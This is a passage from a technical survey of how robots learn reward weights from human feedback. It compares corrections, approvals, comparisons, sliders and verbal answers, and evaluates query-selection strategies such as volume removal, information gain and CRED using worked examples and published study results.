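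Researchers define what a correction rejects in several ways. Jeon and colleagues include every push the user could have made, so a correction counts almost as a demonstration. Fitzgerald and colleagues include only the robot's original motion, so a correction counts as a comparison in which the user supplies one option. As written, their formula doesn't give true probabilities for corrections. If the robot shows rush, Ben's chances of changing it to brisk, gentle or crawl are 0.73, 0.77 and 0.69, which add up to 2.19. These numbers can still be used to compare one candidate user with another, but they overstate how likely each correction is. Mehta and Losey take a middle course and treat slightly altered versions of the user's own motion as rejected. This also suits their neural network reward model, which doesn't require a list of features.

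Approval requires the least from the user, who watches one motion and says yes or no. Under the formula, approving a motion has the same probability as demonstrating it, as though "yes" meant "this is the one I would have picked". The formula therefore predicts that Ben will disapprove of gentle, his favourite, 64% of the time. The problem gets worse as the system considers more motions, and with 1,000 of nearly equal reward, he would disapprove of almost every one. A higher β helps only if the best motion is clearly better than the others. With β = 20, Ben approves of gentle 98% of the time, but a second motion with the same reward would lower this to about half.

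In their simulations, Fitzgerald and colleagues set the burden on the user at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for an approval. The order is plausible, but they assumed the values rather than measuring time or effort.

### When two options are about equal

A plain comparison makes the user pick one of two trajectories even if they see no real difference between them, so many systems also let the user answer "about equal". The accepted and rejected sets cannot represent this answer. If both trajectories are put in the accepted set and neither in the rejected set, the formula gives the answer a probability of 1 for every user, and the system learns nothing from it.

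*Asking Easy Questions* solves this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the user notices. With g as the reward gap of A over B, and β = 1, the three probabilities are

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − g))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + g))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The probabilities of the three answers add up to 1, and with δ = 0 the user never answers "about equal". Despite its name, δ is not a sharp limit. Even when the two rewards are identical, the user answers "about equal" only with probability (exp(δ) − 1) / (exp(δ) + 1), which is 0.46 for δ = 1 and 0.91 for δ = 3.

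How much an answer of "about equal" reveals about the user depends on the pair. With δ = 1, Ben calls brisk and gentle about equal 46% of the time and Ana 38% of the time, so the answer barely helps tell them apart. For rush and crawl, Ben gives that answer 41% of the time and Ana 4%, a ratio of 10 to 1. Someone who finds two very different motions about equal must be trading one feature against another, and the answer shows roughly at what rate.

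The option also reduces misleading answers. Ben picks rush 31% of the time when he has to choose between rush and crawl, although crawl is worth more to him. With the third option available, he picks rush only 14% of the time. The user only needs to recognize indifference, but the system has to know δ, which may vary from person to person. *Asking Easy Questions* includes an extension that learns δ together with the weights.

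### Rankings

A ranking is a series of choices without replacement. The user picks the best of n trajectories, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices. For three trajectories in the order A, B, C, it is

P(A, B, C) = e(A) / (e(A) + e(B) + e(C)) × e(B) / (e(B) + e(C))

where e(T) is short for exp(β w·Φ(T)).

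Suppose the user ranks gentle first, crawl second and rush last. Ben would give this ranking with probability 0.51 × 0.69 = 0.35, and Ana with probability 0.117 × 0.018 = 0.002. The ranking therefore favours Ben by about 166 to 1, while the top choice alone favours him by only 4.3 to 1. Most of the evidence comes from the order of the second and third choices, because Ana would almost never put crawl ahead of rush.

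The formula assumes that the user is equally careful with every choice. People who care only about the winner may order the rest hastily, and the system would then draw strong conclusions from careless answers. Effort also rises with n, since the user has to watch all n trajectories and keep them in mind. Ranking four trajectories replaces six separate comparisons, but the user still has to make most of those judgements.

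### A slider instead of a choice

A comparison records which option the user prefers, but not by how much. Wilde and colleagues let the user move a slider between −1, a strong preference for one trajectory, and 1, a strong preference for the other. They call this scale feedback. Without noise, the position is

position = g / (α G)

where g is the reward gap between the two trajectories, G is the largest gap between any two available trajectories for this user, and α is between 0 and 1. If the result is beyond either end, the slider stops there. A small α describes someone who quickly goes to extremes.

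Ana and Ben both prefer gentle to crawl, so asking them to compare the two does little to tell them apart. The gap is 2.0 for Ana, whose largest gap is 4.0, and 0.4 for Ben, whose largest gap is 1.2. With α = 1, she moves the slider to 0.50 and he moves it to 0.33. But if Ben's α is 0.67, he also moves it to 0.50. The system therefore has to learn α along with the weights, and one slider position may not be enough to tell the two users apart.

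Wilde and colleagues prove that, without noise, the worst-case error with the slider is never larger than with comparisons after the same queries. A comparison narrows the possible weights to half the space, on one side of a flat boundary, while a slider position short of either end gives an exact equation that w and α must satisfy. In their driving simulation with ten features and low noise, where the system chose its queries by information gain, the alignment after ten queries was 0.81 with the slider and 0.67 with three possible answers.

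Real users were much noisier. Wilde and colleagues modelled the noise as a normal distribution and, after a pilot with three people, set its standard deviation to 0.35, more than a sixth of the slider's full length. Their slider had 21 positions in steps of 0.1, so it could in principle carry 4.4 bits. With that much noise, no slider can carry more than about 1.3 bits, however fine its steps.

The table gives the mean results after ten queries for the slider and for choices in the researchers' two drink-serving studies. They chose the queries at random in the first study and by information gain in the second.

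| | Slider, study 1 | Choice, study 1 | Slider, study 2 | Choice, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Log-likelihood of ten held-out answers | −36.2 | −51.2 | −28.8 | −46.0 |
| Rating of the final trajectory (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Ease (1–5) | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Expressiveness (1–5) | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The held-out answers were also slider positions, which might explain why the slider predicted them better. Wilde and colleagues checked this by testing the beliefs from the first study on a mix of slider and choice answers, and the slider still did significantly better. Neither method predicted well, though. If the log-likelihoods use natural logarithms, giving all 21 positions equal probability would score −30.4, about as well as the best result in the table.

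Participants found the slider harder to use (p < .01) and did not find it significantly more expressive, although expressiveness was its purpose. With a slider, the user has to judge the size of a difference and use the scale consistently, which is harder than picking the better option.

### Asking which feature matters

The system can also ask the user why they prefer one trajectory. Basu and colleagues follow each comparison with a second question: which feature was most responsible for the preference? In their model, the probability that the user names feature f is

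P(f | w) = exp(β w_f |ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ exp(β wᵢ |ΔΦᵢ|)

where ΔΦ_f is the difference between the two trajectories in feature f. The user tends to name a feature that has a large weight and also differs a lot between the options.

Asking for the reason behind a choice helps most when the comparison has an obvious answer. Suppose the robot asks the user to choose between the gentle motion and a clumsy one with features (1, 1). The gentle motion is better on both features, so Ana picks it 73% of the time and Ben 90%, and that choice alone favours Ben by only 1.2 to 1. When asked why, Ben names steadiness 73% of the time and Ana 27%, so that answer favours Ben by a further 2.7 to 1.

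When the options are gentle and rush, the second question adds less information than the model implies. The options trade off only speed and steadiness, so someone who picks gentle will almost certainly name steadiness. Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are known, and acknowledge that this is a design choice. If one momentary judgement produces both answers, the system counts the same evidence twice.

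The formula also requires the designer to define every feature so that the user wants more of it. Suppose a user dislikes noise (weight −0.8) and likes speed (weight 0.6), and the options differ by 2 in both features. With β = 1, the formula gives only a 6% chance that the user names noise, their strongest concern. When Basu and colleagues estimate β from real answers, they take the absolute value of the product of weight and difference, which raises the chance to 60%.

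In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues estimated β for the comparisons at 1.6 when they asked only for a preference and at 5.65 when they also asked for the feature behind it. With a reward gap of 0.5, users would pick the better option 69% of the time at the lower β and 94% at the higher one. Thinking about the reason may improve users' judgement, but for the richer questions the algorithm also chose pairs that differed in only a few features, and those pairs were probably easier to compare.

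Ten drivers then answered 20 questions of each kind about how a simulated car should drive. In ten new traffic situations, they preferred the car that had learned from the richer questions 74% of the time. They rated the feature questions 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness and said they were willing to do the extra work. But each richer question requires two answers, so the study shows that the second answer is useful, not that it is more useful than another comparison would have been.

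Users also need to be able to answer "I don't know." Basu and colleagues let one simulated user give this answer when all the features contributed about equally. After 40 questions, the system assigned about 80% of its probability to weights close to the true ones, compared with 60% when the user had to name a feature. But when the system also predicted which questions the user would skip and used those predictions to choose its questions, the figure fell to 23%. The researchers suspect that this model of skipping works badly with their query strategy.

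*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asks users for more detail. Users compare two mushrooms overall, then feature by feature, and describe in words which features mattered. The method assumes that any feature the user doesn't mention had no influence. It can therefore swap the values of unmentioned features between the two mushrooms, keep the same preferred mushroom, and use the result as an extra comparison. If m unmentioned features differ, one answer produces up to 2^m − 1 extra comparisons without further questions to the user.

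The assumption fails when people mention only their main reason. Suppose the feature a user mentions adds 1.0 to the reward gap, and three unmentioned features add 0.5 each. Swapping those three between the two mushrooms changes the gap from 2.5 to −0.5, so the user would now prefer the other mushroom, but the extra comparison still records the original preference. Basu and colleagues' model is safer here because it treats an unnamed feature as less important instead of irrelevant. Peng and colleagues expect most people to care about only a few features, and their method had its largest advantage when one of six features mattered.

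The study also measured the effort involved. Twelve people answered only overall comparisons, twelve added feature comparisons, and twelve added both feature comparisons and a description. Each person answered 30 queries. Those who added only feature comparisons found the task harder (p = .02) and more frustrating (p = .01) than the first group did, and took longer (p = .03). Those who also wrote descriptions did not differ significantly from the first group in difficulty, frustration or time, even though they had the most to do.

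Peng and colleagues conclude that descriptions feel more natural than feature-by-feature answers. Each group had twelve people, so the result could equally reflect differences between the people in the groups. The researchers also gave participants the scoring rules to apply, so the study measures the effort of answering but not how well people know their own weights.

### Answers in words

People often correct each other with phrases like "faster" or "a bit steadier". Jeon and colleagues treat an instruction like this as a choice from everything the user might have said. Each phrase stands for the trajectories that fit it, and its probability grows with their average reward. Unlike the formula with accepted and rejected sets, this one averages the rewards within a set before taking the exponential, so a phrase doesn't become more likely just because many trajectories fit it.

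Suppose the robot shows gentle, and the user can say "faster", "steadier" or "that's fine". "Faster" stands for rush and brisk, "steadier" for crawl, and "that's fine" for gentle. The average reward of the faster motions is 3.5 for Ana and 2.9 for Ben. With β = 1, Ana says "faster" 80% of the time and Ben 23%. Ben would be nearly as happy with brisk as with gentle, but "faster" could also get him rush.

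Modelling what else the user could have said helps the system avoid taking instructions too literally. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that stays still has followed the instruction, but a user who wanted it to do nothing would probably have said so.

A comparative phrase names a feature and gives a direction, so it conveys more than an answer to "which feature mattered?" It also doesn't require the user to watch a second trajectory. However, the user's words have to match the robot's features, and "more careful" might mean slower, steadier or further from the edge of the table.

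Longer descriptions can cover several features at once. Peng and colleagues used descriptions of flight preferences that people had written for an earlier study. One person wrote that they preferred two particular airlines and liked more stops, but disliked long ones. GPT-4 converted each description into a list of the features it mentioned, so the method lost the information about whether the person liked or disliked each feature. The method still learned faster from these descriptions and simulated feature answers than from comparisons alone.

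### How much one answer can carry

An answer can carry at most as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. It reaches this limit only if the user makes no mistakes and every answer is equally likely beforehand. If the system expects the user to approve one motion in ten, for instance, a yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.47 bits on average instead of 1.

| Answer | Possible answers | Most bits | What the user must be able to do |
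|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 2 | 1.0 | Judge one motion against some standard |
| Comparison | 2 | 1.0 | Watch two motions and pick one |
| Comparison with "about equal" | 3 | 1.6 | Also recognize indifference |
| Best of four | 4 | 2.0 | Keep four motions in mind |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | Also order the motions they like less |
| Slider with 21 positions | 21 | 4.4 | Judge the size of a difference consistently |
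| Comparison and one of seven features | 14 | 3.8 | Understand the features and know their own reasons |
| "More" or "less" of one of seven features, or "fine" | 15 | 3.9 | Put the desired change into words |
| Correction, 1,000 reachable motions | 1,000 | 10.0 | Notice a fault in time and move the arm |
| Demonstration, 1,000 possible motions | 1,000 | 10.0 | Produce a good motion from start to finish |

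The limits for corrections and demonstrations are especially optimistic because many of the 1,000 motions will suit the same weights, and an unsteady hand will make the motions harder to tell apart.

### When the system assumes the wrong alternatives

Treating all modes of feedback as one kind of choice requires knowing what the user could have chosen. Suppose the robot's arm is stiff and Ana has a weak wrist. The robot starts to crawl, and Ana wants it to rush, but she can only push hard enough to change the motion from crawl to gentle. What the system learns from this push depends on which motions it treats as rejected.

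| Motions the system treats as rejected | Probability for Ana | Probability for Ben | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush, brisk and crawl | 0.09 | 0.36 | Ben, 4.0 to 1 |
| Brisk and crawl, the neighbours of gentle | 0.26 | 0.40 | Ben, 1.5 to 1 |
| Crawl only | 0.88 | 0.60 | Ana, 1.5 to 1 |

Only the last row matches what Ana could do. A system that assumes she could have made any motion infers that she probably cares about steadiness, when in fact she wasn't strong enough to show how much speed she wanted. More corrections of the same kind would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

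A user may also stop pushing because it is tiring. The simulated teacher of Fitzgerald and colleagues behaves somewhat like this, because it picks the correction with the highest ratio of reward to distance from the robot's motion. If distance is measured in features, Ana and Ben would both change crawl to gentle, so the correction would give no evidence of which of them made it. All three rows of the table would then be wrong. A better model would subtract a penalty for effort from the reward, but the penalty differs between users, so the system would have to learn it too.

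Approval has a similar problem. The simulated teacher approves any motion whose reward reaches a threshold. If Ben approves anything worth 2 or more, he approves of rush. The formula treats his approval as 6-to-1 evidence that the user is Ana, even though Ana would also approve and the answer is therefore no evidence either way.

Jeon and colleagues cite studies showing that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore model approval as a comparison between the motion the user sees and the one the user expected. Ben approves of brisk 73% of the time when he is used to rush, but only 45% of the time once he is used to gentle. His standard rises as the robot improves, and a system that doesn't account for this will wrongly infer that his weights have changed.

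The user's choice of feedback mode can mislead a system in the same way. Jeon and colleagues suggest that when a user switches a robot off instead of correcting it, the system can infer that stopping suited the user better. But the off button may be the only control Ana can easily operate.

None of these cases refutes the choice-set account, because each one fits the formula once the system has the right alternatives and costs. But almost any behaviour will fit if we can choose the alternatives afterwards, which weakens the claim that all modes are one kind of choice. The account is best understood as a common notation in which designers must state their assumptions. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that the system may get an implicit choice set wrong, and they don't expect the account to cover every type of feedback.

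When the user's limits are unknown, the safest assumption is that a correction rejects only the robot's original motion. This loses some information when the user has no limits. If a strong Ana changes crawl to rush, the cautious assumption favours her by 3 to 1, while comparing her choice with all four motions favours her by 6 to 1. Explicit comparisons avoid the problem because the user sees both options and applies any personal standard equally to them. This is a good reason to use them when questions are limited, even though each answer gives at most one bit of information.

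## Choosing questions that reduce uncertainty about the weights

The simplest query strategy picks questions at random. The delivery robot has four equally likely candidates for w and three trajectories: A (fast, close to people), B (slow, well clear of them) and C (moderate in both). The trajectories form three pairs, and a random strategy picks each pair equally often. This takes almost no computation, and because the choice ignores the robot's belief about w, errors in that belief can't affect it. However, random selection picks an uninformative pair as often as an informative one, which wastes questions when the robot can ask only ten.

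How well random questions perform depends on how they are generated. If a simulated car steers and accelerates at random, few people would want most of the resulting drives, and almost any sensible way of choosing questions can beat asking about them. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, rejected this baseline as too weak. For her replacement baseline, she drew two weight vectors from the current belief, computed the best trajectory for each, and asked the user to compare the two trajectories. These questions are already fairly well targeted, because each compares two reasonable drives that suit different users.

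### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by volume removal. Before the final division in Bayes' rule, the updated probabilities of the candidates add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. Let P(q) be the probability of answer q, averaged over the belief. Answer q then removes a volume of 1 − P(q), and since the system expects this answer with probability P(q), the expected volume removed is

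V = Σ P(q) (1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ P(q)²

where the sums run over the possible answers. This is the form in which *Asking Easy Questions* states the rule. In practice, the system samples M weight vectors from the belief and looks for the query that minimizes

Σ_q (Σ_w P(q | w))²

With two possible answers, V reaches its maximum of 0.5 when both are equally likely. The strategy therefore asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. If users never made mistakes, each answer would rule out half of the belief, and this strategy would be ideal.

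Sadigh tested volume removal on a simulated car that shares the road with another vehicle. The reward's five features covered staying on the road, staying in the lane, speed, heading and distance from the other car. A simulated user compared pairs of trajectories using hidden true weights, and the alignment score measured progress over 200 questions. Volume removal learned significantly faster than the baseline that drew two weight vectors from the belief (p < .0001). It also beat a version that searched a fixed sample of questions instead of generating new trajectories (p < .0001).

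These p-values are probably too small. Each test used 2,000 paired measurements, many of which presumably came from successive questions in the same run and so were not independent. The simulated user also seems to have answered without errors, so the experiment could not show what happens when the options in a question are too close for a real person to choose between reliably.

Sadigh also let the algorithms choose feature differences directly, without finding trajectories that would produce them. Active selection still helped, but generating new questions no longer beat searching a fixed set. Feature differences are easier to cover with a fixed set because they have only five dimensions, while a car's movements have many. The advantage of generating trajectories therefore depends on how hard it is to cover the possible behaviours with a sample.

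In the user study, the system started from a reference belief and asked each person ten questions. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate trajectories generated from the learned weights, slightly altered weights, and heavily altered weights. They preferred those from the learned weights. However, most participants ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh acknowledges that the study doesn't show people can use the method to personalize a car. She attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator, but it could also have come from starting everyone with the same belief and asking only ten questions.

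### Why two identical options score best

Volume removal has a serious flaw, which *Asking Easy Questions* identified: a question that offers the same trajectory twice achieves the highest possible score. The proof is short. For a query with n possible answers, write each P(q) as 1/n + e_q. The probabilities add up to 1, so the deviations e_q add up to 0, and

Σ P(q)² = 1/n + Σ e_q² ≥ 1/n

The expected volume removed is therefore at most 1 − 1/n. If all n options are identical, every user picks each with probability 1/n, so every deviation is zero. The question then reaches this maximum even though its answer gives no information about the user.

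The formula for V averages the probability of an answer over the weights and then squares the average, but the middle line of the proof in *Asking Easy Questions* squares first and then averages. For the delivery robot's question about A and B, squaring first would give 0.35 instead of 0.50. An identical pair scores 0.50 in either order, so the theorem holds. But only averaging first matches the method's own objective, under which the question of A against B ties with that of C against a copy of itself for the best possible score.

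Volume removal is flawed because it ignores the final division in Bayes' rule. When the options are identical, the answer halves the probability of every candidate set of weights, and dividing by the total restores the original probabilities. Ten such questions would shrink the volume by a factor of 1,024 without teaching the system anything about the weights.

Volume removal nevertheless worked in Sadigh's experiments. *Asking Easy Questions* explains that the search over trajectories is difficult and usually finds a question that scores highest only among similar ones. Such a question may be more informative than the highest-scoring question overall, so a better search could make volume removal perform worse.

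Even when the options differ, volume removal can select questions that are very hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* gives the example of a robot learning how fast it should move, with all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. With volume removal, the robot may ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A perfectly reliable answer would halve the range, but few people could give one. Asking about 2.5 and 7.5 would also test whether the user's ideal speed is above or below 5. If the reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal speed, the reward gap between the options would be 25 times larger, making the answer much more reliable.

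Whether letting the user answer "about equal" prevents identical options from being optimal depends on the threshold δ. *Asking Easy Questions* reports that it does, and this is true in its simulations, where δ is 1. An identical pair scores 0.64 there, slightly below the maximum of 0.67 for three answers. But when δ is ln 2 (about 0.69), a user who sees two identical trajectories gives each of the three answers with probability 1/3, so the useless question is optimal again.

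### Information gain

Information gain measures how much the system expects to learn about the weights:

information gain = H(w) − E_q[H(w | q)]

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, and E_q is the average over the possible answers. Computing the entropy of a belief over continuous weights is awkward, but Bayes' rule provides an easier route. It implies that P(w | q) / P(w) = P(q | w) / P(q). Taking the logarithm of both sides and averaging over weights and answers gives

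information gain = H(q) − E_w[H(q | w)]

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the weights exactly, which comes from the user's own unreliability. A good question is therefore one whose answer the system can't predict but which each possible user would answer confidently. With M sampled weight vectors, the formula becomes

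information gain ≈ (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂( M P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that one candidate gives an answer, divided by the average probability over all candidates. When the robot asks about A and B, for example, the user with weights (1, 0) picks A with probability 0.88, and the average is 0.50. This user contributes 0.88 × log₂(0.88/0.50) + 0.12 × log₂(0.12/0.50), or 0.47 bits. The user with weights (0.8, 0.6) contributes only 0.03 bits, because that user picks A with probability close to 0.50. The other two candidates have the same probabilities with A and B swapped, so the average contribution is 0.25 bits.

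| Question | Expected volume removed | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | User's own uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A or C | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| C or an identical copy of C | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| C or a trajectory with features (0, 0) | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.67 | less than 0.01 |

The last question has an obvious answer, because C is better for every candidate, and both strategies give it a low score. Only information gain gives a low score to the identical pair. Choosing randomly among the three real pairs would yield 0.14 bits on average, a little more than half as much as the best question. Distinguishing four equally likely candidates requires two bits, so the robot would need more than eight questions even if it always asked the best one.

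The two strategies can also lead to different questions when no identical pair is available. Suppose the user answers A to the first question. The robot now expects the user to choose A over B again with probability 0.65, so the volume score of that question falls to 0.45. The score for A against C rises to 0.50. With volume removal, the robot would therefore ask about A and C next, for an information gain of 0.07 bits. With information gain, it would repeat the question about A and B, which is worth 0.18 bits because the candidates' predictions for it differ more.

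Repeating a question to a real person is clearly unwise, because they will probably remember their first answer and give it again. The formula assigns value to the repetition because the choice model treats every answer as an independent draw. With many trajectories to choose from, the system can forbid exact repeats, but nearly identical questions may cause the same problem.

Information gain measures any reduction in uncertainty about the weights, even if that uncertainty has no effect on what the robot would do. *Active Preference Learning* (2020) therefore proposed choosing questions based on the error in the resulting behaviour.

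### Testing the two strategies

*Asking Easy Questions* compared the strategies in four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses an object into a basket, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches between obstacles. For each task, the researchers simulated 100 users with random weights and generated 500,000 possible questions from random actions. Information gain raised the alignment score faster in every task, with or without the "about equal" option. It also performed better in a further test on three of the tasks, in which the system searched a continuous space of possible actions instead of picking from the fixed set.

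The table shows the average number of mistakes per simulated user, and how often users answered "about equal" when they could.

| Task | Mistakes, information gain | Mistakes, volume removal | Mistakes / "about equal", information gain | Mistakes / "about equal", volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 / 6.3 | 2.8 / 11.4 |
| Car | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 11.0 |
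| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Fetch arm | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 / 9.1 | 2.1 / 11.3 |

The simulated users made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random questions, and they made more mistakes with volume removal than with random questions. Information gain reduced mistakes most in the early questions, which is especially useful when only a few questions can be asked. But the users followed the same choice model that the system used to select its questions. A strategy based on an exact model of users' mistakes should avoid many of them, so the result is weak evidence about whether real people find the questions easier.

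The user studies provide better evidence. Fifteen people took part in the simulated car and tossing tasks, and twelve worked with a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. In each task they then answered 15 questions from each strategy, in random order, without knowing which strategy a question came from.

People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < .005). They were also less likely to say that they could not tell the options apart, and the difference was significant in the driving and tossing tasks. After these two tasks, participants compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights by rating their agreement with the statement that trajectory A, the one from information gain, suited them better than trajectory B. They preferred the information-gain trajectory (p < .05), but people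 tend to agree with survey statements, so the wording may have favoured it.

The user studies support replacing volume removal with information gain, but neither included random questions, so they don't show how much either strategy improves on random selection with real people. *Asking Easy Questions* also uses information gain to decide when to stop, by weighing it against the burden of another question.

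### How good is one question at a time?

Both strategies are greedy, meaning they look only one question ahead. *Asking Easy Questions* shows that, for information gain, greedy selection collects at least 1 − ε times as much information as the best possible sequence of questions if it can ask ln(1/ε) times as many.

The argument relies on diminishing returns, which means a question adds less information, on average, when it comes after other questions. Suppose the best set of ten questions would provide G bits more than the system has collected so far. At least one of those ten adds G/10 bits or more, and greedy selection picks a question at least as good. Each step therefore closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten steps, at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original gap remains, so the greedy questions provide at least 65% of the information in the best ten. The system needs 22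 questions to guarantee 90%.

The theorem assumes that the system chooses from a finite set of questions and evaluates each one exactly. The main simulations used a finite set of 500,000 questions, but the researchers estimated the information gain from only 100 sampled weight vectors. When a system picks the highest of 500,000 imprecise scores, that score tends to be an overestimate. If the system instead generates trajectories by continuous search, it may miss the best question.

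The choice model also has to be correct, including its assumption that answers are independent once the weights are known. If the robot assumes β = 5, it expects the question about A and B to provide 0.74 bits, but a user with β = 1 provides only 0.25 bits. The guarantee then applies to the information that a hypothetical, more reliable user would provide.

A less obvious problem is that the system chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers, while the classical theorem behind the proof concerns a fixed set of questions. For a fixed set, returns diminish on average, but not necessarily after every particular answer. Suppose the robot assigns 90% probability to the user's weights being (1, 0) and 10% to their being (0, 1). Asking about A and B is worth 0.19 bits. If the user gives the expected answer, A, a second independent answer to the same question is worth only 0.03 bits. But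 if the user answers B, the robot becomes unsure which candidate is right, and a second answer is worth 0.47 bits. The second answer is worth 0.12 bits on average, less than the original 0.19, even though its value more than doubles when the first answer is B.

The published proof therefore covers a list of questions chosen in advance, but not the interactive procedure used in the experiments. Greedy questioning may still work well interactively, since adapting to the answers should usually help by letting the system follow up on surprising ones. But the 65% figure is unproven for interactive questioning, which is where people would want to use it. Boutilier's older objection to looking only one question ahead still applies.

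For volume removal, Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of questions needed to converge, and greedy selection has a similar guarantee about the total volume removed. A guarantee about volume is of limited use because a question with identical options removes as much volume as any other, even though its answer provides no information about the weights.

### Are near-ties good questions?

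*Asking Easy Questions* recommends avoiding options that the user finds about equally good. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) start from the seemingly opposite idea that near-ties are the most informative pairs. They study how to collect preference labels for language models. Each prompt comes with two responses, and they aim to predict correctly which response is better for every pair in the dataset, using as few human labels as possible.

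Classical experimental designs reduce the uncertainty of the estimated reward gaps, wherever those gaps lie. Zhao and Jun point out that this can waste labels. If the estimated gap of one pair is 3, give or take 2, the system already knows which response is better, although its estimate is imprecise. For another pair with an estimated gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5, the order is still open. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty:

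remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated reward gap|

The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the system asks about the second.

Zhao and Jun show how large the difference can be with an artificial case of d pairs, each of which tests a different weight. The reward gap is 1 in every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. A standard design that ignores the size of the gaps uses as many labels on each easy pair as on the hard one, so it needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε². Their greedy rule needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. With 32 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions are 3,200 and 132.

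The conflict with information gain is smaller than it first appears, because a pair can be a near-tie either under the mean weights or for every candidate. In the delivery robot's first belief, A and B are exactly tied under the mean weights but far apart for most individual candidates, with a reward gap of 2 in one direction or the other for the two extreme users. This question scores highly on information gain. It also scores highly under the rule of Zhao and Jun, because the estimated gap is zero and the margin of error is wide. Both criteria reject identical options, whose gap is zero with no margin of error.

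The approaches differ when the user is almost indifferent between two options. With a true reward gap of 0.1 and β = 1, the user picks the better option only 52.5% of the time, and the system would need about 1,100 answers to be 95% sure of getting the order right by majority vote. Collecting that many answers may be worthwhile for someone who wants every pair in a large dataset in the right order. A robot that can ask only ten questions has no reason to use them on such a pair, because choosing the wrong option would lower the user's reward by only 0.1.

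Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm, and prove that the main term in its label requirement is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. The factor depends on the largest reward gap, and is about 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2 but about 19 if gaps can reach 5. The other terms make the result irrelevant to small budgets, because with five features the formula for the initial phase alone gives more than 30,000 labels. Adaptive questions are a problem here too, because the confidence bound holds only if earlier answers did not influence the choice of questions. After its main phase, the algorithm therefore asks the annotators all of that phase's questions again and computes its final estimate from the new answers alone.

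### Changing the environment as well as the options

A query strategy can only pick the best of the questions available to it. Because the delivery robot's routes are equally noisy, asking the user to compare them can't reveal how much the user minds noise. Asking about two routes in an imaginary building, where only one uses a noisy corridor, could reveal it immediately.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment together with the two trajectories. For a given environment, it samples weight vectors from the belief, keeps some that point in very different directions, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search tries different environments and returns the one whose best pair scores highest. The inner step closely resembles the baseline that volume removal beat in Sadigh's experiments,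 but with an important difference, which is that CRED compares many such pairs and selects the most informative.

The researchers tested CRED with ten simulated users in three domains. CRED could change the wind in Lunar Lander, the positions of objects on a table in a task where a robot arm carries coffee across it, and the street surfaces in a delivery task. The correlation between true and estimated rewards over a grid of feature values reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in Lunar Lander and within 10 in the coffee task. The delivery task, which has several types of terrain to tell apart, took around 16 questions.

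CRED and a system that chose among randomly generated trajectories in a fixed environment both scored questions by information gain, but CRED learned more accurately. A good scoring formula therefore achieves little if the available questions are poor. Removing either the search over environments or the trajectories based on sampled weights made learning slower or less accurate. Random environments generally did worse than chosen ones, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive with CRED. Those trajectories did not have to reach the goal, so they could cover a wider range of features.

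In a user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. They had instructions about what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the researchers could compare the learned rewards with a known target.

| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Best trajectory under the mean weights, with random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
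| Correlation with target, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with target, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages were significant, except for its accuracy advantage over random trajectories in the coffee task. These are good results for only six questions. The method that did well with simulated users in the delivery task was harder for people to use. However, participants followed instructions instead of their own preferences, and the researchers had translated those instructions into exact weights. The study shows that CRED can recover a stated goal quickly, which may be easier than learning preferences that a person has never put into words.

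The main practical drawback is the computation needed to optimize a new set of trajectories for every candidate environment. Using imagined environments also relies on the user's weights staying the same from one place to another. If someone minds noise in an office but not in a warehouse, an answer about one building may mislead the robot in the other.

### Neural network rewards

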